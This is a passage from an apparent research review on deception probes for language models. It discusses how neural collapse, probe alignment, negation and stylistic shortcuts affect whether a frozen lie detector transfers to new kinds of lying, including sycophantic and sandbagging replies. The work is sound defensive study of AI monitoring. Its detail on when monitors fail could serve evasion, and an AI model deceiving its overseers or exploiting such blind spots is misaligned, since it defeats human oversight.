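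The result is hard to reconcile with Kornblith and colleagues' 2020 experiments. Both groups tested almost the same loss, called NormFace in the 2026 work and cosine softmax in Kornblith's. It transferred slightly better than cross-entropy in the 2026 experiments but much worse in the 2020 ones. Temperature may explain part of the difference, since Kornblith's cosine softmax reached 62.9% on Cars at the lowest temperature tested, above the 60.3% for cross-entropy. The 2026 cross-entropy baseline was also weak, reaching only 25.9% on Cars, less than half of Kornblith's figure, so NONL may have beaten a poor version of cross-entropy.

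Koromilas and colleagues also acknowledge that collapsed activations may not separate subclasses within a broad class well. Their transfer tests didn't examine this case, which is the most relevant one for detecting a lie hidden among honest replies.

### Detail that survives inside a tight cluster

Even a very tight cluster may keep the differences a new task needs. Yang and colleagues merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs, and trained a network on the five labels until it made no training errors. By the standard measures, its activations had collapsed into five clusters, but each cluster contained two smaller ones that matched the original classes. The researchers found these subclusters without using the original labels, then trained a linear classifier on them. It recognised the ten original classes in new images with 93% accuracy, about as well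 as a network trained on all ten labels. The subclusters were still there after 1,000 passes through the training data.

Tight clusters can hold this much detail because a linear classifier can magnify small differences. Suppose two classes have collapsed near (1, 0) and (−1, 0), but each contains two subclasses, at +0.01 and −0.01 on the second axis, each with a standard deviation of 0.002. The CDNV between the two main classes is only 0.000026, yet a probe along the second axis separates the subclasses almost perfectly, because the midpoint between them is five standard deviations from either mean. Such a probe needs large weights, which the usual penalty in logistic regression discourages, so fitting it may require rescaling the activations first.

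Yang and colleagues found the hidden structure in ResNet and DenseNet networks but not in VGG networks. It was also weaker when the merged classes resembled each other. In a network trained on CIFAR-100's 20 natural groups, buses stayed apart from motorcycles, but motorcycles and bicycles mixed together, as did crabs and lobsters. Similarity may also explain why Hui and colleagues saw more damage, since they merged animals with animals and objects with objects.

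A false "I do not know" and an honest one can be the same sentence, so they are more like crabs and lobsters than airplanes and dogs. The differences between honest replies and the lies a monitor most needs to catch may therefore be the least likely to survive. Also, the merged images were all in the training data, but an unknown kind of lie would not be.

### Noticing something new, or telling it apart

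Tight clusters may still help detect unfamiliar inputs, which stand out more when familiar ones are packed closely together. In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) built networks with separate parts for detection and transfer. The main part, the encoder, was for transfer and had an extra loss that pushed neighbouring activations apart. The projector, two fixed-weight layers on top of the encoder, was for detection and encouraged collapse. The researchers trained the networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested both parts on eight other datasets.

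They tested flagging by setting a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images and counting how many unfamiliar ones it also accepted. They tested transfer by fitting a new classifier to the new classes. Lower values are better in both error columns.

| Network | Part | Within-class measure | Unfamiliar images missed | Error on new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | Projector | 0.393 | 65.1% | 66.4% |
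| VGG17 | Encoder | 2.175 | 87.6% | 41.9% |
| ResNet18 | Projector | 0.341 | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| ResNet18 | Encoder | 1.762 | 86.2% | 47.7% |
| ViT-Tiny | Projector | 2.748 | 83.2% | 63.5% |
| ViT-Tiny | Encoder | 5.769 | 90.9% | 52.6% |

In all three networks, the tighter part was better at flagging unfamiliar images and the looser part was better at classifying them. The divided network did better at both tasks than an ordinary VGG17, which missed 94.9% of unfamiliar images and had a 49.5% error rate on new classes.

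Tightness is probably only part of the explanation. With one fixed layer in the projector instead of two, the clusters were slightly tighter, at 0.375, but the network missed 87.4% of unfamiliar images. Much of the encoder's advantage on new classes also came from replacing batch normalization, a standard way of rescaling activations during training. The replacement loosened the clusters and cut the error from 52.0% to 41.9%, but it could also have reduced the error in other ways.

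A monitor facing a new kind of deception may need to do either job, depending on how much the developer knows. Before anyone has caught an example, the monitor could flag unfamiliar replies, but honest replies on new subjects are unfamiliar too. If VGG17's rates held for language models, and 100 of 100,000 replies contained a new kind of lie while the rest were familiar, the projector would flag about 35 of the lies and about 5,000 ordinary replies. Reviewers would read more than 140 flagged replies for each lie they found, and honest replies on new subjects would add to that number.

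Those 35 lies would still be useful, because the developer could refit a probe on them. That probe would have to tell the new lies from honest replies, and the looser activations are better for that. None of the image experiments here, including these two, tested a frozen probe, because the researchers always fitted a new classifier or retrained the network for the new classes. Most of the networks are also small and old by current standards.

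How much collapse would hurt depends on where the new lies fall. If they fall among the known lies, the frozen probe detects them and tight clusters do no harm. If they fall far from both clusters, tight clusters make them easier to flag. But if they fall among the honest replies, only differences within that cluster can distinguish them, and collapse shrinks those differences.

As a precaution, a developer could keep both the original and the clustered activations, as Harun and colleagues did. The developer could leave the language model unchanged and train a small separate network to form tight clusters from its activations. This network could flag unfamiliar replies. If it merged a new kind of lie with honest replies, the developer could discard it and refit from the model's original activations.

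## Why the alignment of directions decides transfer

Whether tighter clusters help a frozen probe detect a new kind of deception depends on the probe's direction relative to that kind's clusters. A short calculation shows how, under a few simplifying assumptions.

### A formula for the frozen probe

Suppose a developer trains a probe with direction w on a known kind of deception, freezes it and applies it to a new kind. Let d and h be the mean activations of the new kind's deceptive and honest replies. For illustration, assume that both sets of activations are Gaussian, with the same covariance matrix Σ within each set.

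The probe's scores for the new lies then follow a normal distribution with mean w · d and variance wᵀΣw. Its scores for the honest replies have mean w · h and the same variance. For a random lie and a random honest reply, the difference between the scores has mean w · (d − h) and variance 2wᵀΣw. AUROC is the chance that this difference is above zero, so

AUROC = Φ(w · (d − h) / √(2wᵀΣw))

where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below t.

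The best linear probe for the new kind uses the discriminant direction b = Σ⁻¹(d − h). Two numbers describe how the frozen probe compares with it:

z = √(bᵀΣb)

c = wᵀΣb / (√(wᵀΣw) × √(bᵀΣb))

The separation z is the gap between the new kind's two classes along b, measured in within-class standard deviations. It is the square root of the best Fisher ratio. The alignment c is the Mahalanobis cosine between w and b, a cosine that gives more weight to directions along which the activations vary more. It equals the correlation between the two probes' scores among replies with the same label.

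Since d − h = Σb, the AUROC simplifies to

AUROC = Φ(cz / √2)

The table shows what happens when the new kind's clusters become three times as tight.

| Alignment c | AUROC at z = 2 | AUROC at z = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (refitted probe) | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −0.2 | 0.39 | 0.20 |

Tighter clusters amplify the effect of whatever alignment exists. They turn a mediocre probe into a very good one if c is 0.5, make no difference if c is 0, and make a bad probe worse if c is negative. As z grows without limit, AUROC approaches 1 for any positive c and 0 for any negative c. This is why a slight misalignment completely reversed the ranking in the earlier example with collapsed clusters.

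The calculation simplifies a proof by Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*. Their proof uses the average of the two classes' covariances, so the classes don't need to have the same covariance. It does require normally distributed scores, and they found that most probes' scores on real activations are close enough to normal. The main exceptions came from sycophantic lies, where extreme scores were more common than in a normal distribution.

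### What tightening does to the alignment

The table assumes that c stays the same while the clusters tighten. This is true if every reply moves towards its class mean by the same proportion, which is unlikely in real training.

Suppose the frozen probe uses only the first of two numbers. For the new kind of deception, the class means are 1 apart on the first number and 3 apart on the second, and the standard deviation within each class is 1 on both. Then z is 3.2, c is 0.32, and the frozen probe has an AUROC of 0.76. Now suppose training halves the standard deviation on the second number only. CDNV falls from 0.2 to 0.125 and z rises to 6.1, but c falls to 0.16, and the frozen probe's AUROC is still 0.76. Only the refitted probe improves, with its AUROC rising from 0.987 to almost exactly 1.

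Training can also shrink the gap between the new lies and their honest counterparts, as in the earlier example, where collapse merged false and honest denials. If two kinds of deception are balanced and independent, the theorem by Luthra and colleagues implies that tightening brings their lines closer to perpendicular, which moves c towards 0.

Tightening the clusters may also change the frozen probe, since a developer would normally train the probe afterward. In the earlier formality example, this would have improved the alignment, because logistic regression wouldn't have tilted the probe without the variation in formality. The probe would then have ranked the new replies correctly. The formula doesn't determine which of these effects is larger in a real model.

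### How truth probes transfer in practice

Ying and colleagues made the most detailed measurements of alignment, working mainly with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They built datasets for five types of truth: definitional (a triangle has three sides), empirical, logical, fictional (Frodo carried the One Ring) and ethical. The first four have about 1,200 statements each, half of them true, and the ethical set has 4,000 short descriptions of actions.

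They added two datasets of lies. In the sycophancy set, the model answered multiple-choice science questions, then answered them again after reading a biography of an expert who favoured a particular answer. A reply counts as a lie if the model dropped its original answer to agree with the expert. In the matching honest reply, the same expert favours the answer the model had already given. The model agrees with the expert in both cases, so a probe can't tell the lies from the honest replies just by detecting agreement.

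The other set contains what Ying and colleagues call expectation-inverted lies. A prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and a true or false statement follows. The researchers labelled the *true* statements as lies because the user now expects falsehoods. They also included the role-play, insider-trading and sandbagging replies from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.

Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on held-out data from its own set. Probes for the five types of truth also transferred well to each other, with a score of 0.99 from definitional to empirical truth, for example. But they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the five types of truth, which means it usually ranked true and false statements in the wrong order.

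The inversion is weaker evidence about deception than it looks, because it partly results from how the data were labeled. By the usual definition, a model isn't lying when it says something it believes, whatever the user expects. A probe that learned to label true statements as lies would rank ordinary statements in reverse, and if it had learned nothing else, its AUROC would be near 0. The failure on sycophancy is more informative, since those labels follow the usual definition and the pairs are well matched.

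### What the Mahalanobis cosine explains

Ying and colleagues then compared each probe's score on another dataset with the cosine between that probe's direction and the direction of the other dataset's own probe. The Mahalanobis cosine predicted the scores with an R² of 0.98, meaning that a straight line accounted for 98% of their variance. The plain cosine had an R² of only 0.56. This cosine was near zero for most pairs of datasets, including pairs that transferred very well. That happens because it weights all 8,192 directions equally, while activations on these datasets vary mostly along fewer than 100 of them.

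The result held up when Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte repeated the comparison on three models, several layers and 24 datasets, including some on gender classification and general language tasks. R² was at least 0.93 in every condition, while for the plain cosine it fell as low as 0.06. When they weighted each dimension by its own variance but ignored the correlations between dimensions, R² on the truth datasets dropped to 0.44.

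However, both studies weight the cosine by the *full* covariance of the test data, which includes the gap between the classes as well as the spread within them. Unlike c, this cosine therefore increases when clusters tighten, even if c stays the same. With c at 0.5, for example, it rises from 0.63 at z = 2 to 0.88 at z = 6. The R² of 0.98 shows that alignment and separation together predict transfer, but not how much each contributes. When Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte used only the within-class covariance, R² fell to 0.83. The formula implies a looser fit in this case, because AUROC then depends on z as well as c, and the relationship is nonlinear.

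An R² of 0.98 is also less surprising than it seems. When computed with the full covariance, the cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If the test set's own probe separates the classes almost perfectly, its scores can nearly replace the labels. The cosine then mostly measures the correlation between the frozen probe's scores and the labels, which is nearly what AUROC measures.

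In an independent check, Al Zami and colleagues built directions from a model playing deceptive and honest characters, one for each of ten families of questions, and tested them on several lie datasets. The weighted cosine again predicted transfer better than the plain cosine, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41, though the result was weaker. They warned that when the probe on the target dataset is near-perfect, the weighted cosine is nearly the same as a measure of how well the tested direction separates the classes.

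The cosine can help explain why a probe fails on a new kind of deception, but it can't predict the failure before that kind has appeared, because computing the cosine requires labelled examples of it. Anyone who has those examples can run the frozen probe on them and measure its AUROC directly.

It is also hard to measure c and z separately. On the truth datasets, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte estimated separations between 88 and 478 standard deviations for the layer they mainly used. These estimates are surely inflated, since an AUROC of 0.95 requires a separation of only 2.3 along the direction a probe uses. They calculated the separations on the same half of the data they used to estimate the means and covariance, and some datasets have far fewer examples than an activation has entries. Taken at face value, their average separation of 285 would mean that a frozen probe with an AUROC of 0.98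 had a c of 0.01. Values such as c = 0.5 and z = 2 are useful for understanding the problem, but a small dataset is unlikely to give reliable estimates of either quantity.

### Negation as a simple case of inversion

A negative c may sound exotic, but adding "not" to a sentence can produce one. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found that several models with 7 to 13 billion parameters represent the truth of simple statements in a plane. One direction in the plane, t_G, separates true statements from false ones whether or not they contain "not". The other direction, t_P, also separates them, but its sign depends on the statement's polarity, meaning whether it is affirmative or negated. The truth directions for the two forms are therefore

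affirmative: t_G + t_P

negated: t_G − t_P

If t_G and t_P are at right angles and have lengths g and p, the cosine between these two truth directions is

(g² − p²) / (g² + p²)

When the general part is longer than the polarity part, a probe trained on affirmative statements also works on negated ones. When the two parts are equally long, the probe performs at chance on negated statements, and when the polarity part is longer, it classifies true negated statements as false and false ones as true.

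In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) found a plain cosine of −0.415 between the two truth directions in a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. If the two directions are equally long, the polarity part is about 1.6 times as long as the general part. The affirmative direction had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, so it ranked the negated statements backwards. The general direction, which Vicidomini found using both forms, scored 0.954 on negated statements, so the model clearly did represent their truth.

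The balance between the two parts changes from layer to layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements about which country a city is in. Probes from layers 4 to 10 were nearly perfect on the original statements but had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones. Probes from the middle layers onward worked on both.

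At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and t_G about 10%. If we use these shares as estimates of p² and g², the cosine is about −0.6. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%, which gives a cosine of 0. In later layers, t_G explained more than t_P. Poulis and colleagues therefore argue that the plane belongs to one stage of the model's processing and is not a universal property of truth directions.

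The prompt can also change a direction. When Poulis and colleagues asked the model whether a statement was correct, the truth direction for simple facts became almost perpendicular to the one they had found without a question. So the alignment between two kinds of deception depends on the layer, the prompt, and presumably anything else that changes how a model processes the text.

Researchers can correct for the second direction once they know about it. A summary of *Truth is Universal* reports that a detector based on the general direction, t_G, was 95% accurate on lies a model told in 52 realistic scenarios, compared with 79% for logistic regression. The size of the gain is uncertain, because the paper's conference abstract gives only 82% for complex lies. The author also acknowledges that t_G may be a combination of other features, in which case it could fail if the setting changed in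 some other way.

Finding a direction without labels is risky because an unsupervised method can easily find the one that causes inversions instead of the one that prevents them. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte suggest that such a method could supply the direction for a new kind of deception, so that calculating the cosine would no longer require labelled data. Vicidomini tried something similar on pairs of true and false statements, some affirmative and some negated, without using the polarity labels. The main direction of difference had a cosine of 0.959 with the polarity direction, which causes inversions, and only 0.157 with the general direction, which prevents them.

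### When the training labels have two meanings

Good results on the training kind of deception can't rule out an inversion on another kind, because two different labels may agree on all the training data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. With allies, the true bit always matches the answer the model is supposed to give, so a probe trained only on allies may have learned either one. With rivals the two are opposites, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.2 for the true bit must have an AUROC of 0.8 for the prescribed answer.

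Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, a probe trained on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit when the model was talking to rivals. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth was still linearly readable. The first probe's score alone could easily have been mistaken for proof that the model had learned to hide the truth.

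Separating the two labels may not explain the whole gain, because the better probe had labelled examples of conversations with rivals and about twice as much training data. The prompt also states the bit explicitly, so the probe may just be reading a stored copy of it.

A second experiment is more relevant to frozen probes. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 different system prompts and trained a separate probe for each, using only allies. These probes' AUROCs on rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single frozen probe, trained on allies under another prompt, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on rivals under all 14. For one prompt, the probe trained on that prompt and the frozen probe were both perfect on held-out allies, but they scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals, so their scores on allies couldn't have shown which one to choose.

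### Training one probe on several kinds

Joint training, fitting one probe to labelled examples of several kinds of deception at once, can find a direction with a positive c for all of them. Suppose two kinds have the same spread and separation, and their best directions have a Mahalanobis cosine of −0.2. At z = 6, a probe trained on either kind alone has an AUROC of 0.20 on the other. The direction halfway between them has a cosine of 0.63 with each, which gives an AUROC of 0.996 on both. With looser clusters, at z = 2, the same direction has an AUROC of only 0.81.

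One probe can therefore cover more kinds of deception when the clusters are tight. If ten kinds had mutually perpendicular directions, a probe pointing equally along all of them would have a c of 0.32 with each. Its AUROC on each kind would be 0.67 at z = 2 and 0.91 at z = 6. On an eleventh kind perpendicular to the other ten, it would still score 0.5 at either z.

The probe that Ying and colleagues trained on all their datasets performed about as well on each dataset as the best probe trained on a single dataset. That fits the earlier explanation that the kinds of deception share a direction that narrow training misses, but the ten-kind example shows that a probe could also succeed by adding up unrelated directions. Because the joint probe was trained on labelled examples of every kind, its success is little evidence of how it would perform on a kind that nobody has labelled.

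Combining data doesn't always help. In their role-play experiment, Al Zami and colleagues pooled 150 questions from all ten families and got an average AUROC of 0.881 across five lie datasets, compared with 0.911 for the best single family. However, they computed their directions as differences between averages. Unlike logistic regression, this method doesn't search for a direction that works on every family.

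### Shared and separate directions

To find out whether general and specific directions coexist, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the datasets, deleted its direction from every activation, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this several times. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading, and the next few directions also did well on every dataset.

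They then deleted these directions, along with others that only some datasets shared, and trained probes on each dataset separately. Most of the new directions were accurate on their own dataset and close to chance on the others. So a single dataset contains both directions that transfer and directions that don't.

In another test, Ying and colleagues erased everything a linear probe could use to detect one type of truth, then trained new probes on the other types. These probes still classified their own data perfectly but did no better than chance on the erased type. They also no longer transferred to some of the remaining datasets, though they still transferred to others. Even types of truth that transfer almost perfectly to each other must therefore have some directions of their own. Ying and colleagues see truth as several directions, each shared by some datasets, rather than as one direction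 or many unrelated ones.

They also tested whether these directions affect a model's output. They added each one to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B while it processed 1,024 factual questions, and measured the log odds of the right answer against a wrong one of the same type. Most directions specific to one dataset raised the log odds, by 0.05 on average, which increases the odds of the right answer by about 5%. The general direction lowered the log odds by 0.07.

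These effects are small, and the test favoured the specific directions, because most of them came from factual data and the questions were also factual. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence the model's answers. If so, the general direction could still be useful in a monitor, which only has to read activations. But a direction that the model itself uses for every kind of falsehood would be more likely to detect a new kind of deception.

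### Post-training can change the alignment

Ordinary post-training seems to move these directions even when nobody is trying to change a model's geometry. Ying and colleagues compared chat models with the base models they came from, before any post-training. They trained probes on four of the five types of truth, leaving out ethics, and tested them on sycophantic lies:

| Model | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
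| Llama 70B | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Llama 8B | 0.74 | 0.59 |

By the formula, a drop from 0.74 to 0.62 means the product of c and z roughly halved. The weighted cosine between the truth and sycophancy probes was also lower in the chat models, but it can't show which of the two changed, because it includes the full covariance. The sycophancy probe in the 70B chat model still scored above 0.95 on its own data, so a loss of separation is unlikely to be the main cause. It seems more likely that sycophantic lies remained easy to detect, but along a direction further from the one for ordinary falsehoods.

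The evidence is less consistent outside the Llama family. In two Qwen models, the difference appeared only when the researchers put a stronger penalty on the probe's weights, so the result partly depends on how they trained the probe. Ying and colleagues also suggest that the change in geometry may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. That is possible, but they compared only a handful of models and didn't test whether restoring the old alignment would make a model less sycophantic.

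The Llama results suggest that a developer who tries to tighten clusters by training further on honesty labels could change the alignment as well as the spread, and measures such as CDNV on the known kinds of deception wouldn't detect the change in alignment. To check for it, the developer could leave one known kind out of the training and measure a frozen probe's AUROC on that kind before and after. An improvement would be encouraging for that kind, but the alignment with a kind nobody has seen could still have worsened.

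## When tight clusters are made of wording and style

Training that pulls lies together and honest replies together acts on every difference between the two sets. If the lies in a dataset are also more formal, or follow a different instruction, that difference can make the clusters tight and far apart. A probe can then separate the training data perfectly while detecting very little deception.

### Many directions fit the same data

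Suppose a developer has 200 labelled replies, each with an activation of 8,192 numbers. If a vector is at right angles to all 200 activations, adding it to the probe direction changes no training score, and such vectors span at least 7,992 dimensions. With this much freedom, a probe can usually separate the training replies even if the labels are random. Held-out replies from the same dataset are a better test, but they contain the same surface cues, so a probe that detects only wording would also do well on them.

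Training uses little of this freedom. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights puts no weight on directions at right angles to all the training activations, and Ying and colleagues found that activations vary mostly along a small fraction of their dimensions. The main choice left is how to divide the weight among the features that differ between the classes, and training favours those with the largest gaps. A feature with a gap of 3 needs only a third of the weight to move the scores as far as a feature with a gap of 1, so using it incurs a smaller penalty. Logistic regression without a penalty behaves similarly because, on data that a linear boundary can separate, gradient descent approaches the direction with the widest margin, meaning the largest distance between the boundary and the nearest examples.

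Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, showed that a classifier can rely on a shortcut even when another feature predicts the label perfectly. They generated 1,000 training examples of 300 numbers each. One number always equalled the label, +1 or −1. Another was ten times as large but had the right sign in only 90% of examples, and the rest were noise. A classifier that used only the first number would never make a mistake. Logistic regression also classified every training example correctly, but it got fewer than 40% right on new examples where the large number had the right sign only 10% of the time. It had used the large number for the training examples where its sign was right and fitted the noise in the others.

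There were more examples than dimensions here, so a shortage of data doesn't fully explain the problem. Puli and colleagues proved that the problem can persist in that case if the misleading feature is large enough. Yoo and Skapars found that, in real activations, the directions a probe weights heavily appear to encode surface features of its training set.

Puli and colleagues' remedy is a loss that pushes all training examples towards the same margin. In their data, this forces the classifier to use the reliable number, because the large one has the wrong sign in a tenth of the examples. The remedy depends on those exceptions, because a cue that matches the label every time can produce equal margins by itself. Many deception datasets have such a cue, because a system prompt tells the model to lie in every deceptive example and to be honest in all the others.

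A developer who tightens clusters by updating the whole model also risks making the model itself represent the cue at the expense of deception. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a result of this kind for a small neural network, in a setting where the correct rule depends on a combination of two features and a simpler cue correlates with the label. When that correlation is as strong as possible, the cue eventually dominates what the network learns.

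### A small gap in deception and a large one in wording

Suppose each activation has two numbers, one for deception and one for wording. In the training data, lies exceed honest replies by 1 on the first number and by 3 on the second, and the standard deviation within each class is 1 on both. The difference of means is

w = (1, 3)

and discriminant analysis gives the same direction, because the spread is equal on both numbers. On average, a lie scores 1 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 10 points higher than an honest reply. The difference between a random lie's score and a random honest reply's has a standard deviation of √(2 × (1² + 3²)) = 4.47. If the clusters are Gaussian, the earlier formula gives

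AUROC = Φ(10 / 4.47) = 0.99

The developer then freezes the probe and applies it to a new kind of deception with the same gap of 1 on the deception number. If the new lies and their honest counterparts are worded alike, the average difference in scores falls to 1 and the AUROC to 0.59. If the wording gap reverses, the average difference is 1 − 9 = −8 and the AUROC is 0.04. A probe that used only the deception number would have an AUROC of 0.76 in training and in both new cases, so the frozen probe does much better than that probe in training but much worse on the new kind of deception.

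Halving the spread of both numbers, for the old and new kinds of deception, raises the training AUROC to about 1.00. On the new kind, the AUROC rises to 0.67 when the wording gap vanishes and falls below 0.001 when the gap reverses. The rise to 0.67 is small compared with what the tighter clusters allow, since a probe that used only the deception number would now score 0.92.

Reversals occur in real models. In several of the models that played Jayabahu's game, probes trained on allies ranked the truth perfectly on rivals at earlier layers but almost exactly backwards at the last layer. The choice of layer can therefore determine whether a probe tracks the truth or the prescribed answer.

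Real training may not shrink the spread evenly. The table gives the results for a probe fitted by discriminant analysis after each change, assuming the clusters for the new kind of deception have the same spread as the old ones.

| Spread halved on | CDNV | AUROC in training | No wording gap | Reversed wording gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither number | 0.200 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| Both numbers | 0.050 | 1.00 | 0.67 | < 0.001 |
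| Wording only | 0.125 | 1.00 | 0.55 | < 0.001 |
| Deception only | 0.125 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.16 |

The last two rows have the same CDNV but very different results on new kinds of deception. Discriminant analysis gives more weight to a number with less spread, so tightening the wording number tilts the probe further towards wording, to (1, 12), while tightening the deception number tilts it back, to (4, 3). The probe that transfers worse has slightly higher training scores, so a developer relying on those scores would choose the wrong probe. A loss that rewards tight clusters could produce either change.

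### Five models trained on right or wrong answers

Zolfaghari's experiment comes closest to showing this pattern in language models. It fine-tuned two copies of each of five models, one on correct answers to questions about common misconceptions and the other on plausible wrong answers. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Zolfaghari then tested whether probes could distinguish the "honest" copy's activations from the "dishonest" copy's.

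The AUROC reached 1.000 within the first three layers in four models and 0.9997 in the fifth, Pythia-1.4B. The Fisher ratio peaked at 767 in the last layer of Gemma-2-9B. If that ratio was measured along the line between the class means, the means were about 28 standard deviations apart.

Zolfaghari froze the probes and tested them on exam questions in seven new subjects. A second test used 106 questions in the original style, reworded by swapping words, restructuring sentences, or translating them into another language and back.

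| Model | Lowest effective rank | AUROC on new subjects | AUROC on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.06 | 1.00 | 0.52–0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.06 | 1.00 | 0.58–0.59 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.58 | 0.91 | 0.54–0.56 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 60.5 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.55–0.57 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93.9 | 0.99 | 0.55 |

Neither geometry fixed the probes' poor transfer to paraphrases. The best and the worst paraphrase scores both came from the two models with the lowest ranks, Llama and Qwen.

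This is only weak evidence that geometry doesn't matter. All five models scored close to chance, so there is little difference for geometry to explain, and the model families differ in many other ways. The low ranks also may not reflect tight clusters. In one layer, 1% of the dimensions held 99.9% of the activations' energy, and a few dimensions that large could bring the rank close to 1 on their own.

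Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends heavily on how the training questions were phrased. But that doesn't explain why the probes didn't fail on the exam questions, which share neither topic nor phrasing with the training set. Different fine-tuning may explain part of the drop. Zolfaghari acknowledges that the models in the paraphrase test may not have had the same fine-tuning settings as those in the main experiment, because the original computing environment was lost. Scores from the paraphrase-test models on the original wording of the 106 questions would show how much the rewording itself matters.

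### What the probes may have detected instead

The good results on new subjects are also hard to interpret. Every honest activation came from one fine-tuned model and every dishonest activation from another, so a probe could succeed by detecting which model produced the activation. That cue stays the same when the subject changes, which could explain the near-perfect transfer without any shared representation of honesty.

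Zolfaghari tested for this by fine-tuning two more copies of each model on random subsets of data, with no difference in honesty between them. Probes distinguished these copies with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onward in all five models. Fine-tuning alone evidently changes a model's activations enough to account for perfect separation.

Zolfaghari argues that the fingerprint is largely distinct from the honesty direction, because the average cosine between them was only 0.02 to 0.05. But, as with the truth probes, a plain cosine near zero doesn't show that two directions are unrelated. In Llama, the average was 0.038, about three times what we would expect from two random directions in 4,096 dimensions. Each fine-tuning run probably also leaves its own fingerprint, so the direction that separates the two control models may not match the fingerprint in the honest and dishonest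 pair.

A better check would be to train a probe on one pair of honest and dishonest models and test it on another pair fine-tuned with a different random seed. Zolfaghari made three such pairs from Gemma-2-2B but reported each pair's scores separately.

Some of the separation comes from the answers themselves, because probes on a single model that had not been fine-tuned separated the right answers from the wrong ones with AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.84. Fine-tuning added the rest, through the fingerprint, a change in how the models represent the answers, or both.

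The study doesn't test strategic lying either. A model trained on wrong answers may simply learn to give them, and Zolfaghari did not test whether it still believed the right ones, which is why he calls the behaviour "synthetic dishonesty". The experiment shows that near-perfect separation can coexist with near-chance transfer, but not how real lies would cluster.

### When only the style changes

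Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, avoided the fingerprint problem by taking both classes from the same model. Kumar used four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. In the main dataset, a system prompt tells the model to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely. On clean data, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 at every size.

Kumar then tested the probes on eight styles, which a summary of the paper lists as pirate, Shakespearean, childlike, academic, slang, robotic, poetic and sarcastic. For two of the models, Kumar also trained new probes on the clean data plus four of the styles and tested them on the other four.

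| Training data | Test data | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral style | Neutral style | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Neutral style | All eight styles | 0.759 | 0.485 |
| Neutral and four other styles | Four unseen styles | 0.979 | 0.983 |

The probe for the larger model fell to chance, then recovered almost completely when trained on more varied data. The activations must have contained a signal that works across styles, which training on neutral text alone had missed. The first probe's failure is not evidence that deception is harder to detect in larger models, because the difference between the two sizes disappears once the training data include several styles.

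Kumar didn't measure how tight the clusters were, but replies in a single style vary less than replies in five, so the result suggests that looser training clusters can help. In the two-number example, suppose the developer collects more varied training data, so that the standard deviation on wording within each class rises from 1 to 3 while both gaps stay the same. CDNV worsens from 0.2 to 1.0, but discriminant analysis now gives wording much less weight, and the direction becomes (1, 1/3). If the new kind of deception still has a standard deviation of 1 on both numbers, the more varied training data raises the frozen probe's AUROC from 0.59 to 0.75 when the wording gap vanishes, and from 0.04 to 0.50 when it reverses. The difference of means wouldn't improve, because it ignores spread.

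### Does Kumar's result rule out a single direction?

Kumar also concludes that deception doesn't lie along a single direction. Probes that used only the direction along which the data varied most had AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.80. With the top five directions, the AUROC was above 0.90 for every model.

This test shows that deception isn't the largest source of variation, but one well-chosen direction may still be enough to detect it. The direction of greatest variance often has nothing to do with the label, as in the earlier example where the length of the reply varied far more than anything else. A linear probe that uses five components still combines them into one vector, and the ordinary probes, which reached at least 0.998, were single vectors too.

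Transfer between datasets is better evidence. Kumar's other datasets consist of role-play and answers that contradict the model's own beliefs, and probes transferred poorly between the three. To test whether the choice of layer was the cause, Kumar retrained the probes at the layer that worked best for the target dataset. This made transfer slightly worse in the two largest models, so layer mismatch doesn't explain the failure. But the probes could still have failed because narrow training missed a single direction that works on all three datasets, just as it missed the direction that worked across styles.

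Kumar ruled out one other explanation more convincingly. A model may be less certain of its next word when it lies, and a probe might detect only that uncertainty. Kumar removed the part of the probe scores that this uncertainty could predict, and the AUROC fell by at most 0.004.

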